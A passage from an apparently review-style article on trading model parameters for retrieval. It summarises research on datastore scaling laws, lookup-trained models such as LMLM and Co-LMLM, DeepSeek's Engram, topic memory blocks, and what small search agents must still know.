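To see how small a model can be in practice when it is trained, Houliston and colleagues trained two-layer models with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters and looked for the smallest that recalled at least 95% of the facts. Without a database, the required size grew roughly linearly, at about 8.14 parameters per fact plus a constant of 5,171. For ten thousand people, or 40,000 facts, that is about 331,000 parameters, which means the models stored just under one bit per parameter. Growth was somewhat slower than linear for small data sets, and the researchers do not explain why.

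With a database, the required size also rose at first but levelled off at around 1,000 facts. When tested on new databases of people who had not appeared in training, models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. These models had memorised the people in their training data even though they had a lookup tool. Models trained on more facts wrote correct queries about the new people.

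Presumably, memorising was the easier solution until there were too many people to memorise. If so, access to a tool during training does not guarantee that a model will learn to rely on it. The training data also has to make memorising hard. (Some developers now hide facts from the model during pretraining for this reason, which the next section covers.)

### Fine-tuning in new facts or teaching lookup

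A developer who wants an existing model to answer questions about, say, a company's staff can train the facts into its weights or train it to query the staff database. Houliston and colleagues compared these options on three open SmolLM 2 models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and three of Meta's open Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion). They fine-tuned each model on between 500 and 50,000 invented facts until it answered at least 95% correctly. They then checked for side effects with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a passage.

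Training facts into the weights lowered HellaSwag scores, and the loss was greater for smaller models and longer lists of facts. Even the larger models lost some ability when trained on more than 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query the database kept almost all of their original scores at every list size, and with the 500-fact database each kept at least 98%. They learned to query in fewer than 20 training steps, whereas memorising 50,000 facts took thousands.

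The researchers also measured how much each model's next-token probabilities changed on 100 ordinary prompts. Memorising changed them much more than learning to query did, especially in small models. Most of this change, and most of the drop in HellaSwag scores, came early in training, while the model was still learning the bulk of the facts, so a developer probably could not avoid the harm by stopping a little sooner.

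HellaSwag is a narrow test of general ability, and the models trained only on questions about invented people. A developer would normally mix in ordinary text to limit forgetting. Learning to use tools can also cause forgetting. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024), models learned tasks one after another, either directly or by calling a tool. The models that called tools learned each task more accurately but forgot more of the earlier ones, unless their training also replayed old examples. With replay, they learned to use the tools almost perfectly. Houliston and colleagues also found tool training slightly unstable and had to stop it early to prevent a loss of ability.

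The memorising models' one advantage is speed, because a model with a database must write a query, wait for the result and read it every time.

### A scaling law that includes the datastore

Many of the passages that real search engines return do not contain the answer. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much retrieval helps under these conditions. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from text in the same collection that the models had not seen. They used nine tests covering science, common sense and general knowledge. For each question, a search system put the five best-matching passages in the context.

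A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. The loss here measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, so lower is better. Singh and colleagues fitted

$$L = L_0 + A\,n^{-\alpha} + B\,d^{-\beta} - C\,n^{-\delta}\,(t/10)^{-\zeta}\,\log(1+\eta r)$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters, $d$ the number of training tokens and $r$ the number of tokens in the datastore, all in billions, and $t = d/n$ is the number of training tokens per parameter. The other symbols are constants that they fitted separately for each test.

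$L_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text. The terms with $A$ and $B$ are the extra loss from a limited model and limited text, and they shrink as the model and text grow. Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. It grows with the logarithm of the datastore's size, so each doubling of the datastore adds about the same amount. The exponent $\delta$ determines how the gain changes with model size, and $\zeta$ determines how it changes with the number of training tokens per parameter.

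On Natural Questions, for example, $\delta$ is 0.604 and $\zeta$ is 0.258. A model one-tenth the size, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, gains about four times as much from the same datastore ($10^{0.604} \approx 4.0$). Ten times as many training tokens per parameter cuts the gain to about 55% ($10^{-0.258} \approx 0.55$). Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine tests. On the other two, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, larger and better-trained models gained more.

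The law predicted results for combinations of model size and training text that were not used in the fit, with an average error of 6.3%. A simpler law, in which every model gains equally from a datastore, had an error of 7.0%, and a law with no retrieval term had an error of 9.2%. So the gain from retrieval does depend on the model, but this dependence is a small adjustment to the overall gain. Predictions for the smallest model were poor when the fit excluded it, with an average error of 33%.

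### Most of the gain comes from a small datastore

Singh and colleagues found that a datastore with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed from retrieval. Enlarging the datastore up to twentyfold added little. This could favor running a small model with a small datastore, depending on what the gain consists of.

At one token per parameter, a model with a billion parameters retrieves from a billion tokens of randomly chosen web text. Few samples of that size would contain the founding year of a particular museum, so much of the gain in likelihood probably comes from passages on the right topic that do not state the answer. Singh and colleagues read some of the retrieved passages and found that they often matched the topic but lacked the specific name or date. Some passages did help. When asked when anyone was last on the moon, a model answered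 "200 years ago" without retrieval and 1972 with passages about the Apollo programme. Yet the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stayed nearly constant across their models. The 91% figure is therefore a poor guide to how large a datastore should be for rare facts.

They also calculated how many training tokens each datastore token replaces. They used the scaling law to estimate how much additional training text would have lowered a model's loss as much as retrieval did, then divided that amount by the size of the datastore. Each datastore token replaced more than one training token once models were trained on more than about five tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4). On Natural Questions, one datastore token replaced 0.23 training tokens at one training token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred.

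Below the threshold, a model still learns so much from each new token that the text is better used for training than for retrieval. Above it, further training helps less and less, and retrieval compares well. Current models are far above it. The Meta model from the previous section, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. However, retrieval does not necessarily bring a large benefit at a high ratio. It may compare well only because more training would have achieved almost nothing.

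### Small models gain in likelihood, large ones in accuracy

Singh and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they counted correct answers instead of measuring the probability of the right one. On all six multiple-choice tests for which they could fit error rates, larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and a wrong answer 2%. A passage on the right topic triples both, to 3% and 6%, so the model still chooses the wrong answer. A larger model might start with 10% for the right answer and 12% for the wrong one, and the same passage might raise only the right answer, to 15%. That is an increase of only half, but the model now answers correctly.

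The researchers' third measure supports this account. It compares the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of the other options, before the model chooses one. On five of the six tests, the models that gained more on this measure also gained more in accuracy. The pattern therefore reverses once the comparison includes the wrong answers. Small models seem to take the topic from a passage, while larger ones seem better at using the passage to tell the options apart.

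The main qualification to the second theorem is that using retrieved text can take more ability than copying. Houliston and colleagues' database returns the value itself, so a model only needs to be able to copy it, and extra parameters add nothing. A model that receives five web passages has to work out which of them matters and what follows from it, and that ability improves with size and training. A better search engine solves only part of the problem. When Singh and colleagues put the correct answer into the search query to imitate a nearly ideal search, scores rose modestly on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, with larger gains for larger models, but barely changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

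The largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters, and the experiments used a single search system without re-ranking the results. Stronger systems would probably show larger gains.

### Retrieving text the model has already seen

Retrieval is useful even when the datastore contains only text that the model trained on. When Singh and colleagues replaced the unseen text in the datastore with training text, their models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters kept 72–92% of the gain from retrieval. The advantage of unseen text was greatest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero as training increased. This fits the finding that models fail to store many of the facts in their training text and cannot always recall the ones they do store.

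In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment with much larger models. They pretrained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters and let each one search the collections it had trained on. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. They fitted a curve to the models' scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much more training compute each model would have needed to reach the score it got with retrieval.

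| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 147 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 503 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 786 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 1,573 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

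The 6.4-billion-parameter model with retrieval scored about the same as the 12.6-billion-parameter model without it, and the 36.8-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat the 77.8-billion-parameter model without it. On this test, retrieval replaced roughly half of a model's parameters and some of its training text, far less than the 25-fold and 50-fold savings reported in 2022. The increase in compute that would match the benefit of retrieval also fell from 7.2-fold to 2.9-fold over the four larger models, so the saving may well be even smaller for today's largest models.

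The full datastore held some text that the smaller models had not reached in training, but restricting it to about the amount each model had seen gave similar MMLU scores. Because 14% of MMLU appears in these collections, the search could also have found the test questions themselves. Removing documents that overlapped with the questions made little difference.

Retrieval helped more in science and mathematics (equivalent to 6.2 times the compute on average) than in the humanities (2.5 times), although one might expect it to help most in subjects that depend on remembering facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that technical material may be harder to absorb in pretraining, and that the extra text may give the model more room for processing as well as more information. The idea about processing resembles the earlier finding that even meaningless filler can help a model recall a fact.

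They also found that the best text for training is not necessarily the best text for searching. In earlier work, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the web collection DCLM scored 53.4% on MMLU, against 42.9% for one trained on another collection, FineWeb-Edu. When Llama 3.1 8B used the two collections as datastores, its scores were almost equal, at 76.4% and 76.6%. A developer could therefore reasonably train a model on one collection and have it search another. Singh and colleagues likewise suggest dividing a collection into a part for the model to learn and a part for it to look up.

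### Rare facts save the most parameters

Retrieval helps most with rare facts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of SimpleQA's questions from its weights, and 74.0% when Fang and colleagues let it search. No plausible increase in the model's size would produce the same gain. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well models recall scholarly references, helps explain why. Across 16 models, recall quality followed an S-shaped curve that depends on the logarithms of two quantities, the number of parameters and how often the topic appears in training text. If a topic is ten times rarer, a model has to be several times larger to recall it equally well, whereas a datastore needs only one document that states the fact.

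The datastore does have to contain the relevant document in readable form. Fang and colleagues tried several versions of Wikipedia as the datastore for SimpleQA. With a standard version from 2023, Llama 3.1 8B answered 55.4% of the questions correctly. With a 2025 version that they extracted themselves, keeping tables and information boxes that other versions often lose, it answered 69.0% correctly. Adding the other web pages that SimpleQA lists as sources raised this to 85.2%. The model was the same each time, so the total gain of about 30 points came from changing the datastore.

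The datastore's contents also help explain why Singh and colleagues saw the gains level off early while Shao and colleagues did not. Shao and colleagues built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, 70 times larger than the largest one Singh and colleagues used, and scores on factual questions kept rising as it grew. The full datastore raised Llama 2 7B from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. Wikipedia alone, with under 5 billion tokens, gave 72.6% on TriviaQA and matched the full datastore on Natural Questions, because the answers to Natural Questions come from Wikipedia. Size seems to matter mainly because a larger collection is more likely to include the right source.

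A datastore also takes computation to build and storage to keep. Shao and colleagues prepared theirs with a search model of only 177 million parameters, which took much less computation than training a language model on the same text. Singh and colleagues used a search model with 8 billion parameters. Preparing the datastore for their 30-million-parameter language model took 12 times as much computation as training the model, but for their 3-billion-parameter model it took only a quarter as much. Retrieval reduces what the model has to store, but the whole system can end up larger. Singh and colleagues' 20-billion-token datastore needs about 4 gigabytes for its index and up to 80 for its text, while the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

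### Where the saving runs out

With a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, Llama 2 7B scored higher on TriviaQA and Natural Questions than Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B did without retrieval. On MMLU, the full datastore raised its score only from 45.8% to 49.3%, and no smaller model overtook a larger one at any datastore size. Fang and colleagues found larger gains on MMLU with a newer search system, a re-ranking stage and a datastore with more scientific and mathematical text, so the small gain here was partly due to the search and the datastore.

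Results in mathematics are similarly split. Singh and colleagues saw almost no benefit from retrieval on GSM8K, where the models already had every number they needed and the search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Fang and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B from 48.7% to 56.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by retrieving from a datastore that included specialised mathematics collections. Nearly a third of those problems appear in the collections, which inflates the gain. But when they removed the overlapping documents in tests of their own pretrained models, a meaningful improvement remained.

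Shao and colleagues also compared two families of open models that differ in how well they were trained. On trivia questions, retrieval helped Pythia models, trained on up to 300 billion tokens, about as much as it helped OLMo models, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens of better text. Models apparently learn early to copy an answer out of a passage. On MMLU, the OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, gained from the datastore, while a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters stayed close to chance even with the retrieved passages in its context.

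## Training models to look facts up rather than memorise them

Adding a search tool to a finished model puts text in its context but removes nothing from its weights. Training the model to use the tool does not seem to remove stored facts either. In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, learning to query a database changed finished models much less than memorising facts did, so the models probably kept most of what they had already stored. The model is as large as before, and a fact such as a person's birthplace may now be stored in both the weights and the database.

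To keep facts out of the weights, a developer has to change pretraining, because that is when the model learns most facts. The ordinary loss counts every token, so a model that has memorised Zhu's birthplace has a lower loss on the word "Shanghai" than one that has not, even if a database will later supply the answer. Singh and colleagues point out that REALM, RETRO and Atlas had already used retrieval in training, which can move some knowledge out of the parameters. But those systems still trained on the factual words, so a model could lower its loss by memorising whatever the search failed to find.

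### Hiding the answer from the loss

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models in a way that removed most of the benefit of memorising facts. The conference version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), calls these models limited memory language models, or LMLMs. The first step is to insert a lookup call before every specific fact in the training text, which is about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

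GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote these calls for about 2,000 passages. It treated a fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769). Because GPT-4o had access to the whole passage, some of its calls could not be predicted from the earlier text, which is all a model has when it writes from left to right. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B briefly on the annotations and discarded the calls whose entity or relation it predicted least well. They then trained a fresh copy on the cleaned passages and used it to annotate the rest of the collection.

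The database contains 54.6 million triplets, drawn from the whole collection. They cover 9.5 million entities and use 8.5 million different relation names, so the annotating model evidently did not keep to a standard list.

The paper's example sentence about Napoleon looks like this during training:

| Text, in order | What it is | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Original text | Yes |
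| (opening marker) Napoleon | Start of the call, and the entity | Yes |
| (separating marker) Birth Date | The relation | Yes |
| (marker requesting the value) | End of the query | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 | Value from the database | No |
| (closing marker) | End of the lookup | No |
| August 15, 1769. | Original text resumes | Yes |

The loss is the usual one with some positions missing:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

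where $\mathcal{I}$ contains every position except the returned values and the closing markers. The date appears twice, and the model does train on the second copy. By then the first copy is in the context, so the model only has to repeat it, and memorising the date would hardly lower the loss any further. The model also trains on the query, which teaches it that a birth date belongs at this point and how to ask for one.

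When the finished model writes an opening marker and a query, software turns the query into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and finds the triplet with the most similar vector. The query can therefore be worded differently from the triplet, which matters with 8.5 million relation names. If no triplet is similar enough, the software returns the word "unknown". Otherwise it adds that triplet's value to the context, and the model continues writing.

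### Better biographies from a small model

Zhao and colleagues trained LMLMs of four sizes from scratch. For each, they also trained a standard model with the same design and text but no lookups. They scored the models' biographies with FactScore, which splits a text into single claims and reports the percentage that a trusted source supports. At 382 million parameters, the standard model scored 14.0 and the LMLM scored 31.9. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0.

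The comparison with Llama 2 somewhat favours the smaller model. Llama 2 trained on general web text, while the LMLM trained on Wikipedia and used a database made from it, which suits a test about people with Wikipedia pages. The researchers also raised the probability of the lookup markers during this test. On T-REx, in which a model completes a factual statement, they forced a lookup at the blank. The LMLM got 58.1% correct, against 52.0% for the standard model and 60.5% for Llama 2 7B. These scores show how much a lookup helps once it happens, but are weaker evidence of whether the model would have made it unprompted.

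With the database switched off, the LMLM's T-REx score fell to 38.5%, well below the standard model's, so it had stored fewer of these facts. Some of that 38.5% is probably guesswork. One item is about the profession of an Indian man born in 1968, and "actor" is a fair guess for someone with a Wikipedia page. In a separate experiment on invented author profiles, the loss on the returned values fell quickly under ordinary training but stayed high when the researchers excluded those values from the training loss.

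On five standard tests of language understanding, the standard model averaged 37.7% and the LMLM averaged 37.8%. Guessing would give 30.7%, so both models scored close enough to chance that the tests could have missed a real loss of ability.

The comparison with ordinary retrieval is mixed. Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters the four most relevant Wikipedia passages for each question. It scored 20.1 on FactScore, below the 23.9 of a same-sized LMLM, but 75.8% on T-REx, far above the LMLM's 58.7%. Whole passages cover more than triplets do, and some contain the T-REx sentence word for word. The researchers used OpenAI's original GPT-2 rather than the standard model they had trained on Wikipedia. Without retrieval, that standard model beat the original by 16 points on T-REx, so giving it the passages might have widened the T-REx gap.

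Lookups make the text longer, so it takes more compute to process, and an LMLM can only look up facts that fit into a triplet. The largest model in the experiments had 382 million parameters, and pretraining used only Wikipedia text.

### Searching with the model's internal state

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, dropped both the triplets, with their schema of entities and relations, and the written query. A Co-LMLM writes a single marker at the point where a fact belongs. Software then searches an index using the model's hidden state at that marker, the vector from which the model would normally predict its next token. Each entry in the index pairs a vector with a short piece of text, copied from a source document and linked to it.

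To make these vectors useful for searching, the researchers had a small model write a question for each fact in the training text. Take a batch of facts, and let $f_i$ be the hidden state at the marker for fact $i$ and $q_i$ the vector for its question. Training then reduces

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i / \tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(f_i \cdot q_k / \tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the questions in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. This loss is small when the hidden state is closer to its own question than to the others. A matching term compares each question with all the facts. The researchers add the average of the two, with a weight of 0.25, to a next-token loss that again leaves out the returned facts.

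As in the earlier work, a large model annotated a sample of documents and smaller models learned to annotate the rest. Here, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents. In a check of 790 annotations, 76% were right in every part, and the small models missed 19 of 723 facts. The Wikipedia index has about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million for a rebuilt version of the earlier LMLM. The training data also included 90 billion tokens of educational web text, and an index that includes this text has 2.2 billion entries.

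Taking the query from the hidden state improved both accuracy and speed. Co-LMLM scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, while a variant that was trained on the same annotated text but writes its queries in words scored 7.5% and took about 13 times as long to form each query. Nobody can read a hidden-state query, but the retrieved text is readable, and an operator can correct or delete a fact by editing its entry.

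The table compares models with 360 million parameters trained on both Wikipedia and the web text. In the columns with passages, the models also receive four passages found by a keyword search of Wikipedia.

| Test (% correct) | Standard | Standard with passages | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, index off | Co-LMLM with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 9.2 | 48.8 |
| PopQA, rare subjects | 18.9 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 | 51.8 |
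| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 86.4 | 54.5 | 33.3 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM does better than ordinary retrieval on rarer facts and worse on more common ones, and combining the two gives the best results on every test. The retrieved passages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and a more recent copy and a better search would probably have helped the standard model. Feldman and colleagues note that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is uneven because SimpleQA Verified is a closed-book test and Co-LMLM had an index to search.

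The evidence on language understanding is better than it was for the first LMLMs. On the same five tests, the standard model averaged 55.0% and Co-LMLM averaged 55.1%. These scores are far enough above chance that a serious loss of ability would show. Among the models trained only on Wikipedia, the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM scored 40.6%, slightly below its standard counterpart's 41.8%.

Nearly all of Co-LMLM's errors occur because it doesn't retrieve the right fact. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, it got 45 wrong. In 32 of these the lookup returned the wrong result, in 12 the model never looked up what the question asked for, and in one it had the right fact but failed to use it.

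### A lookup table inside the network

Other designs keep facts inside the model but in separate parameters. Memory layers, for example, are large trainable tables of keys and values, and the network uses only a few rows for each token. According to *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), Berges and colleagues (2024) raised scores on factual tests by adding such tables to some of a model's feed-forward layers.

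*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, a table indexed by short runs of tokens. It is meant to save the network routine work. In one earlier study, a model took about six layers to work out who "Diana, Princess of Wales" was, although the answer is always the same. At two of the 30 layers in DeepSeek's model, Engram applies a hash function (a fixed rule that turns any sequence into a row number) to the last two tokens and to the last three to find the matching rows.

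The same words can mean different things in different places, and unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. The network therefore multiplies what it finds by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot \hat{k}_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{h}_t$ is the normalised hidden state at token $t$, $\hat{k}_t$ is a normalised vector computed from the retrieved rows, $d$ is the dimension of both vectors, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rows do not match the context, the gate is close to zero and the rows have little effect.

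Parameters given to Engram's table are not available for the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Most of such a model's parameters are idle for any given token, so Cheng and colleagues fixed the total size and the computation per token and varied how the idle parameters were split between experts and Engram. In a model with about 10 billion parameters, the loss was 1.725 with all the idle parameters in experts and 1.711 with about 20% of them in Engram. The best share for Engram was 20–25% at both model sizes they tried. Above that, the loss rose again because a table cannot do the experts' computation.

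They then trained two versions of a 27-billion-parameter model. The first has 72 selectable experts per layer. The second has 55 and uses the 5.7 billion parameters this saves for Engram. A third, larger model has more Engram rows but is otherwise the same as the second.

| Test (% correct) | Experts only, 27 billion | With Engram, 27 billion | More Engram, 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, many of them rare) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
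| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

With total size and computation per token held equal, Engram improved reasoning more than recall of facts, which suggests that its main effect is not to store more facts. Cheng and colleagues think that it frees the early layers from reassembling familiar phrases, leaving more layers for everything else. Consistent with this, they found that the Engram model's output at layer 5 most resembles the experts-only model's output at around layer 12. The larger table helped less consistently. It did not change the MATH score and lowered scores on two of the four programming tests, although the researchers think that it needed more training.

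The researchers also switched Engram off in the finished model, which then kept 29% of its original score on TriviaQA and 81–93% on reading comprehension. But the rest of the network had always trained with Engram on, so part of the damage may come from its sudden absence. For that reason, they did not try to interpret the effect on reasoning.

### Memory blocks chosen by topic

Pouransari and colleagues, at Apple, divided a model's parameters by subject matter. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, split each group into 16, and did this twice more, giving 65,536 groups at the lowest level. A group can have its own block of memory parameters, trained only on that group's documents. A smaller network, the anchor, trains on all the documents or stays fixed after its own pretraining. For a question about a chemical element, for example, software finds the closest groups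 and attaches their blocks to the anchor's feed-forward layers.

The method is meant to protect rare facts. In an ordinary model, training on other subjects keeps changing the weights that store these facts, whereas a block for chemistry changes only when the model trains on similar text. With an anchor of 1.4 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on the atomic numbers of the rarest elements from 17% to 83%.

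This budget has two parts, the full bank of blocks and the portion the model loads for any one question, which can be far smaller. For example, an anchor with 160 million parameters loads 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. When Pouransari and colleagues fixed the anchor and loaded memory together at 410 million parameters, the best split was about one part memory to ten parts anchor. They warn that the ratio may differ for other budgets, or when the anchor and memory train together.

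A 410-million-parameter anchor with its chosen blocks averaged 45.9% on seven tests that need specific knowledge. An ordinary model of the anchor's size, trained on as much text, averaged 41.1%. The extra parameters account for little of the difference, because replacing the chosen blocks with a single general block of the same size gave 41.8%. The blocks worked slightly better when the anchor was first trained alone, which suggests that a model stores rare facts more easily once it has learned the language around them.

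The experiment does not settle whether moving facts out of the anchor improves reasoning, which the researchers leave to future work. On six tests that need only common knowledge, the anchor with the general block averaged 55.5%, against 53.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that moving rare facts into the bank freed capacity in the anchor. But the general block adds 50 million parameters, and the tests mostly involve reading a passage or working out what a word refers to, rather than long chains of reasoning.

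### How far facts and skills come apart

Separating facts during training seems to work better than removing them afterwards. When Merullo and colleagues deleted components from a finished model, it lost only part of its closed-book knowledge, and its arithmetic got worse by even more. Co-LMLM answered half as many TriviaQA questions as a standard model when its index was off, and its language understanding was intact when the index was on. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ.

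The separation is also incomplete. Some facts may stay in the weights because an annotator missed them or a document implied them without stating them. Zhao and colleagues deliberately keep other knowledge there, such as the fact that people have mothers and birthplaces, because it applies in many contexts. Their models are meant to look up only the particular names and dates. GPT-4o or Gemini made this division by following a prompt, so the experiments show that a model can learn a given division between facts and skills, but not that this division is the natural one.

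Freeing storage did not reliably make the rest of the model more capable. Models with outside stores stayed about level at language understanding, though they should have improved if memorised facts had been taking up capacity needed for skills. Jelassi and colleagues (2024), whom Pouransari and colleagues cite, found that adding experts without adding computation per token improves memorisation while reasoning levels off. Reasoning may therefore depend more on how much computation a model does than on how much it can store. That would explain why Engram, which leaves the early layers less to compute, showed the clearest gains in reasoning.

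These results come from LMLMs and Co-LMLMs with fewer than 400 million parameters, which are too small to tell us whether a developer could shrink a capable model to a small core of skills. None of them was tested on multi-step reasoning.

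## What a model must still know in order to search well

If a database can supply birthdays and founding years, a developer might try to train a small model that reasons well and looks up nearly everything else. Andrej Karpathy calls this a "cognitive core". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thinks pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the internal algorithms that solve problems. He wants to keep the algorithms and remove much of the knowledge. He guessed that in 20 years a model with a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation. Such a model might have to look up facts, but "it knows that it doesn't know" them.

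At a conference in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar ideal: "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and every tool it could need (BigDATAwire, *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts*, 2025). He called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous", because they are slow, expensive and unreliable at it. He said OpenAI was not about to release the tiny model he described.

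One argument for a small core is that it needs less computation and memory. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that a model asked about the most important email in an inbox also computes with the weights that store the order of the kings of England. A mixture of experts avoids some of that computation, but its weights still have to fit in memory, which is limited on a phone.

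Karpathy also argues that knowledge may hinder models because they rely on it too much. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that sometimes skipped the search and gave a wrong answer from memory, and once confused a legal case with an unrelated one it remembered. A smaller agent got these questions right. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often such errors happen.

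*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) provides the best evidence that reasoning fits into a small model. Its 3-billion-parameter model scores about as well as the far larger Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics and programming. Its developers suggest that reasoning with checkable answers compresses well, while open-domain knowledge needs many parameters. However, a search question omits most of the information needed to answer it, unlike a competition problem, which states nearly all of it.

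Goedecke doubts that the most useful models will ever be pure reasoners. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. If models learn the same way, removing the examples may remove the technique too. He also cites Anthropic's finding that larger models have more abstract concepts. A small model might have a pattern for dogs, while a large one also has patterns for animals and pets. Good reasoning may need abstractions that do not fit into a small model.

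Karpathy accepts part of this. He says a core needs "some basic curriculum" of knowledge, because a model that must look everything up cannot think in its head. In 2024, he also wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. He expected models to grow before they shrink, since developers would need large models to rewrite that text. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a core has to know.

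### What each step of a search requires

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents on recent and obscure facts, includes a question about two software flaws of the same type. The first became public in 2026 and lets an attacker build a link that runs code when someone clicks it. The second is in an email marketing tool, involves two PHP files with very similar names, and has a severity score 0.7 points higher. The agent must find the year of the second flaw, which is 2020.

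The question doesn't name the type of flaw, but a security specialist would recognise it as cross-site scripting, the term that public records of such flaws normally use. A model that hasn't learned the term can only search with the question's own words, such as "malicious link executes code", and will probably get general advice about suspicious links. The records it needs are online, but to find them it must first infer that this kind of attack has a name and search for that name.

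| Step | What the model has to do here | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | Realise that it cannot recall a flaw from 2026 | Roughly where its own knowledge ends |
| Naming the right thing | Recognise the attack as cross-site scripting | The vocabulary of the field |
| Wording a query | Combine that term with "email marketing" and "PHP" | That public catalogues of flaws exist, and how they phrase entries |
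| Judging relevance | Reject other types of flaw and other kinds of tool | What an email marketing tool does |
| Reading a technical passage | Find the right severity score in a record | That a record may give scores on several versions of the scale |
| Noticing what is missing | See that a promising record proves little without the other flaw's score | What a complete answer would have to establish |

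The model mostly needs vocabulary and some idea of how a field organises its information, and doesn't need to know either flaw in advance. It could look up much of that background too, but only after noticing that it lacked it.

Current agents rely heavily on their own knowledge when they choose what to search for. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model analyzed, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document in more than half of the queries. An agent trained differently might follow retrieved leads more often.

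### Holding the documents fixed

A search agent can fail because the model writes poor queries or because the search engine returns poor results. BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions with answers that are hard to find but easy to check, cannot separate these causes because agents search the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the test to use a fixed collection of documents. OpenAI's o3 model proposed web pages to support each clue, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking them and looking for replacements. The researchers then added misleading pages found by searching the web for parts of each question. The adapted test has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with about six supporting documents per question. In November 2026, *CORE* tested agents on it and on a newer version with 553 million documents.

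Chen and colleagues gave each model the same search tools. The table shows accuracy with a keyword search engine and with a neural one, which matches text by meaning. The last column shows accuracy when the researchers put all the supporting documents in the model's context.

| Model | Keyword search | Neural search | Neural searches per question | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 | – |
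| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 | 93.5% |
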